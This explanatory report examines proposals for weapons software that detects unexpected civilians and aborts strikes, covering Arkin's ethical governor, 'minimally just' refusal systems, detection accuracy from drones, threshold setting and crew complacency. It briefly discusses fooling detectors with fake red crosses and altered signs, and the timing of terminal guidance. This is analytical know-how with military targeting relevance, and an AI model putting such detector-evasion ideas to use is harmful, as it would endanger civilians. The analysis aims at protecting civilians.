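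More than 100 states have pushed for a new law on autonomous weapons, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty negotiated within a year (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026, summarising The Guardian). The conference that could have started those negotiations ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so they agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument with no settled legal status. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames the United States as well as Russia.

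Even the treaty that most states wanted might not have covered the most common case. A pilot who marks a truck has selected the target, so under the ICRC's definition the drone that follows it is arguably not an autonomous weapon, even if the pilot loses the picture for the last 50 seconds of flight. Commanders could address this themselves by setting a maximum release distance for each area. The distance could be long over empty trenches and short near villages, and over towns they could forbid release unless the drone is on a cable.

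## Proposals for weapons that detect people and abort

Software that can keep a drone on course for a truck after the radio link fails could perhaps also abort the attack if people appear near the truck. Researchers have proposed systems like this since the late 2000s. In most of these proposals, a camera on the weapon or a nearby aircraft films the impact point, and software looks for people or protected places that the attackers did not expect. The software then halts the attack, steers the weapon away or warns the crew.

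### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known early version with US Army funding. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The program runs between an armed robot's control software and its weapons, and checks every attack. It blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition, such as the one on damaging a hospital, or that the robot's orders don't require. For other attacks, it starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm would still be too great for the target's value, it tries less effective weapons, and it blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

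Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulator. In one run, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings, even though people in the taxi might die.

The team stated their assumption that the robot could already tell soldiers from civilians. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a machine would have to make such distinctions correctly before any ethical rules could help. This objection is especially serious for a last check, which consists mostly of finding out whether someone is sitting in the taxi.

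### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a much narrower system, which they call minimally just AI. People still choose every target. The weapon carries software that can only abandon the strike, which it does if it recognises a protected object or behaviour that the targeting staff had not expected, such as a red cross, the stored location of a school or hospital, or people surrendering. Galliott and Scholz call Arkin's governor "maximally just" because it reasons about everything that is permissible, including proportionality, and they think such reasoning is likely to go wrong.

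A short list of things to recognise makes the software simpler but leaves out most civilians. Galliott and Scholz hope such weapons could prevent accidents like the one at Grdelica, where a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed. But passenger trains and children in courtyards are not marked with a red cross. To protect them, the weapon would have to react to any unexpected person, who is much harder to recognise than a symbol designed to be seen.

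### Lewis's alerts

At CNA, a research organisation in Virginia that works for the US military, Larry Lewis studies how strikes kill civilians. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) draws on more than 2,000 real incidents and sorts them into 12 pathways to harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that one of the most frequent pathways in recent American operations was people moving into the target area around the time of the attack. Drone operators often zoom in on the target in the last moments, which leaves anyone approaching outside the picture. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

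Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would watch that wider area and alert the crew when more people appear. It could also compare the imagery used for the collateral damage estimate with a recent picture and flag changes such as an extra car beside a house. A third function would warn the crew if the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they were following. They suggest that an alert about people near the car might have triggered an automatic pause in Kabul in 2021.

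For that to work, the software would have had to count people, since the strike cell already knew about two of the six there. Even a perfect count would not have helped at Uruzgan, where the crew thought the passengers were fighters. Lewis and Ilachinski likewise argue that precision weapons do not help civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the target.

### What exists by 2026

No public evidence shows that any armed force uses a weapon that aborts by itself when an unexpected person appears. In 2014 slides archived by NDIA, a US defence industry association, Arkin wrote that using AI to reduce ethical infractions "does not yet appear anywhere". In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski still saw no military seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

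Some of the components exist. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, shows a standard detection program detecting red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Two Australian companies also trained software to recognise surrender, which is shown labelling a person with a white flag and two people with their hands up, away from a rifle. These pictures show that the software can work, but they don't show how often it does.

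Athena AI, an Australian company that the American firm SightLine has bought, makes the closest thing to a product. Its co-founder Stephen Bornstein says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that the software makes a "wave-off" possible if a civilian enters the strike radius, though a human must still authorise the attack. Australia's defence science agency tried the system with soldiers who direct air strikes, in an exercise where civilians and protected people kept changing roles. Bornstein says it made the soldiers' decisions faster and more lawful. He was describing his own product and gave no figures, so his account is weak evidence of how often a wave-off would come in time.

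Palantir's later addition to Maven rechecks the intelligence behind a target rather than watching the ground. Maven originally identified objects in drone video, which is closer to what Lewis and Ilachinski propose. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after US forces began using Maven there. That doesn't prove Maven caused the increase, but it is a reason to doubt that better object recognition protects civilians when it isn't set to look for them.

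### How well software finds people from the air

The best public evidence on how well drones can detect people comes from search and rescue, where the task is also to find small figures from the air. Military systems may do better with costlier cameras and secret training data, but outsiders cannot check this.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small standard detector, YOLO11n, on thermal images from recordings not used in its training. It found 54.5% of the people, with about one false alarm in every seven frames. Their own smaller detector found 32.7% of people when the training and test frames came from the same recordings, and 12.3% when they came from different ones. A force about to bomb a town it has never filmed should expect a detection rate closer to the lower figure than to a manufacturer's best score.

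They also filmed volunteers with a drone camera. The software easily found someone in red walking on pale gravel from 117 metres up, but it could barely detect a person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes.

| Conditions | How often the software found the person | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal images, new recordings | 54.5% | Venkat and Anjali |
| Colour photographs of mountain searches, new places | 45% | Venkat and Anjali |
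| Walker in red on pale gravel, from 117 m | Up to 92% of frames* | Venkat and Anjali |
| Still person in earth tones, from 60 m or higher | 0 to 7.5% of samples* | Venkat and Anjali |
| Colour images in low light | 0% | *AegisBench* (2026) |

*The person was among the software's 16 likeliest spots, which is an easier test than a firm detection.

The footage covers one site on two afternoons, so it cannot show whether clothing, stillness, shade or height caused the misses. A bright vest greatly improved detection at 60 and 90 metres, but people sheltering from an attack rarely wear one and tend to keep still.

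The last row comes from a test of three detectors on two standard collections of search photographs, both taken in calm, clear weather. *AegisBench* applied optical models of haze, smoke, rain and darkness to the photographs to simulate disaster conditions. In low light all three detectors found nobody, however low the testers set the detection threshold, and real night footage gave a similar result. Thermal cameras don't need daylight, so a force attacking at night would use those and get results closer to the first row.

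A detector can also do well on a standard test and then fail in real use. Venkat and Anjali describe one that found 84% of the people in a standard set of mountain photographs. When the researchers Manzini and Murphy ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search party and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

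An abort system has an easier task than a search team because it only needs to find one person in a group. If it finds each person 54.5% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds at least one of two people 79% of the time (1 − 0.455²) and at least one of five 98% of the time. In practice the misses are correlated, because the same dusk or tree can hide a whole family. Software also has trouble counting people in crowds, because figures a few pixels wide merge. A weapon set to abort above five bystanders could count eight people standing close together as four and fail to abort.

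False alarms also add up over many frames. Suppose the detector looks at two frames a second for 20 seconds and makes 0.14 false alarms per frame, the thermal figure. It would make 5.6 false alarms over the whole picture. If the blast area fills a tenth of the picture, it would contain 0.56 of them on average, and about 43% of empty targets would set off at least one alarm (1 − e^(−0.56), if the alarms are random). Requiring a detection in several frames in a row would remove brief false alarms, but not those from a warm rock that looks like a person in every frame.

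### Pixels and seconds

People in infrared images from drones typically cover a few tens of pixels or fewer, according to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026). In a field test in India, *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) found detection steadier at a height of 20 metres than higher up, though the software still sometimes missed people farther back in the grass. A falling weapon also gets closer to the people below, but by then it has little time left to abort.

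From 100 metres up, a hypothetical camera with a 40-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide would cover a width of about 73 metres on the ground, and a person seen from above would be roughly four pixels across. A small drone diving at 20 metres a second would then be five seconds from impact and might just have time to turn away, while a bomb falling at 250 metres a second would have 0.4 seconds left.

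Ten seconds before impact, the bomb would still be 2.5 kilometres away and would need a lens that magnified 25 times as much to get the same detail. The picture would again cover only 73 metres, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost twice that distance in ten seconds, so it could start outside the picture and reach the target before the bomb. For fast weapons, it is better to put the detector on a second aircraft with a wide view, provided that aircraft has a link to the bomb.

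### People under a roof

An overhead thermal camera is no better than an ordinary one at finding people indoors, because it measures the temperature of the roof. The same is true of people in basements, tunnels and covered trucks. Lewis and Ilachinski cite confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting, where the attackers had assumed civilians had fled.

Thermal cameras can sometimes detect people under trees. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone that combined many thermal images taken along its path to remove the leaves from view. It found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. The drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre a second, and the people had to keep still. The method might work for a planned strike on an undefended camp, but not for people under a roof, which has no gaps to see through.

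An abort system would probably not have saved most of the people killed in the homes that Israel bombed in Gaza. It might have helped more at Minab, where a class of preschoolers was out in the yard, if the missiles had carried a suitable camera and had somewhere safe to divert.

### A hundred strikes

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 strikes have unexpected civilians at the target. The detector finds 80% of the civilian groups in view and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 80 strikes. Every alarm stops the strike.

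| | Strikes stopped correctly | Strikes that go ahead with civilians there | Needless aborts | Chance of civilians after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 groups in view | 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 in 76, or 5% |
| 10 groups in view, 10 indoors | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 in 84, or 14% |

When everyone is in view, the system stops four-fifths of the strikes that would have hit civilians, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If half the groups are indoors, the detector is just as good at spotting people in view, but the system misses more groups than it saves, and only half of its alarms are correct.

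Alarms are also less reliable when unexpected civilians are rare. If such civilians are present in only 2 of every 100 strikes, the same detector stops on average 1.6 of those 2 strikes and 9.8 of the other 98, or about six needless aborts for each correct one. Devitt and colleagues write that strikes wrongly called off through natural error "should be infrequent". Even with a fairly good detector, how often this happens depends on how many strikes have no unexpected civilians present.

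### Who sets the threshold

A detector gives each possible person a score, and someone has to set the threshold that triggers an alarm. After a week of needless aborts, a commander will want to raise it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 10% to 2% and detections from 80% to 50%. With everyone in view, needless aborts fall from 8 to about 2, and correct ones fall from 16 to 10. The commander would notice the drop in needless aborts within days, but would learn that the weapon was missing more people only if someone investigated who had died.

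Venkat and Anjali found that when they set the threshold of the detector YOLO11n at one location and used it at others, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that researchers who improve such detectors seldom check whether the detectors' confidence scores are reliable, so a commander who asks for 90% certainty may not get it.

Armed forces could fix the threshold before a campaign and require a second person's consent to change it. Arkin's design similarly requires two people's permission to change the governor's law-of-war rules. This safeguard would be worth copying, but if the detector gives too many false alarms, commanders who can't raise the threshold can leave the system switched off. Reducing false alarms at unfamiliar places therefore matters to civilians as well as to the military.

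### People as a way to stop a strike

An armed group that learns how the system works could try to make the weapon abort by keeping civilians beside its rockets or painting red crosses on its trucks. Galliott and Scholz answer that the weapon should react only to unexpected things. If staff already know about a false red cross, they can account for it when they approve the target, and the weapon will ignore it. They add that misusing the symbol to deceive an attacker is perfidy, a breach of the law of war, and that checking with the Red Cross would expose the misuse. Devitt and colleagues suggest software that also recognises the outline of a tank with a red cross painted on it.

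These answers work better for symbols than for people, because a real child beside a rocket store is a civilian whoever put the child there, and the attacker has to count that child with or without the software. The tactic is not new, since crowds in Gaza stopped some Israeli strikes in 2014 without any software. An automatic abort does help an opponent by making the response more predictable, but it lasts only until the commander looks again and decides whether a later attack would be lawful. A group could gain much more from stopping a strike on a launcher about to fire than from protecting a warehouse for an afternoon.

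Opponents could also try to fool the recognition software. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a program read them as 45-mph speed signs. Another team found that standard detectors still recognised the signs. Galliott and Scholz side with the second team and argue for sharing the data openly so that engineers can keep testing for such tricks.

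### What crews make of silence

Devitt and colleagues describe protective AI as a safety net that "doesn't detract from anything that a human would do". That is true only if people keep doing what they did before. They may not if they expect the software to catch mistakes, as some staff reportedly did with Maven before Minab.

A useful detector could leave civilians worse off. Suppose 20 planned strikes would each hit an unexpected group of people, and half the groups are indoors by the time of the strike. Crews who watch each site all evening notice half of the groups, whether indoors or outdoors, and stop 10 strikes. The detector alone stops 8. If the crews keep watching and their misses are independent of the detector's, the two together stop 14. If the crews stop watching because the detector is running, only 8 strikes are stopped, fewer than before it was installed.

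Galliott and Scholz warn that people who rely on machines for difficult decisions may lose the skill of making them. They direct this warning at more ambitious systems than their own, but it applies to theirs too. One remedy is a display that separates "nobody found in the open" from "this area is not visible" and puts every roofed area in the second category. A crew attacking a house would then see that the detector had checked only the path and the yard.

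### Stopping or advising

Lewis and Ilachinski mainly propose alerts, while the weapon that Galliott and Scholz describe aborts the attack on its own. If crews had only seconds to respond, could not tell correct alarms from false ones, and acted on half of them, alerts would halve both numbers in the first row above, to 8 correct stops and 4 needless ones. Alerts would improve on this only when the crew has information that the detector lacks, for example that the warm shape in the yard is a boiler.

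People also ignore advice. The screeners at Uruzgan reported children, and warnings about outdated intelligence reached commanders before Minab. Both attacks went ahead because nothing required anyone to stop them. But a machine that can abort an attack and can't be overridden will sometimes protect a launcher that is about to fire on a town, so its false alarms can also kill civilians.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype system that advises people who send armed robots on missions, and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the machine. For a system that detects people, an override makes sense before the weapon is released. An alarm would hold the weapon unless a named officer looked at the picture and recorded a reason for going ahead, much like the override for out-of-date target files.

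Once a drone under terminal guidance has lost its link, there is no operator to advise, and only onboard software can stop it. If it detects people while heading for a fixed target and has somewhere empty to come down, it should abort on its own, because a needless abort only wastes a drone and doesn't involve the proportionality judgement that Jensen and the ICRC disagree about giving to machines. But the officer who hands over control has to decide beforehand whether the target is urgent enough to switch the abort off, without being able to see who arrives later.
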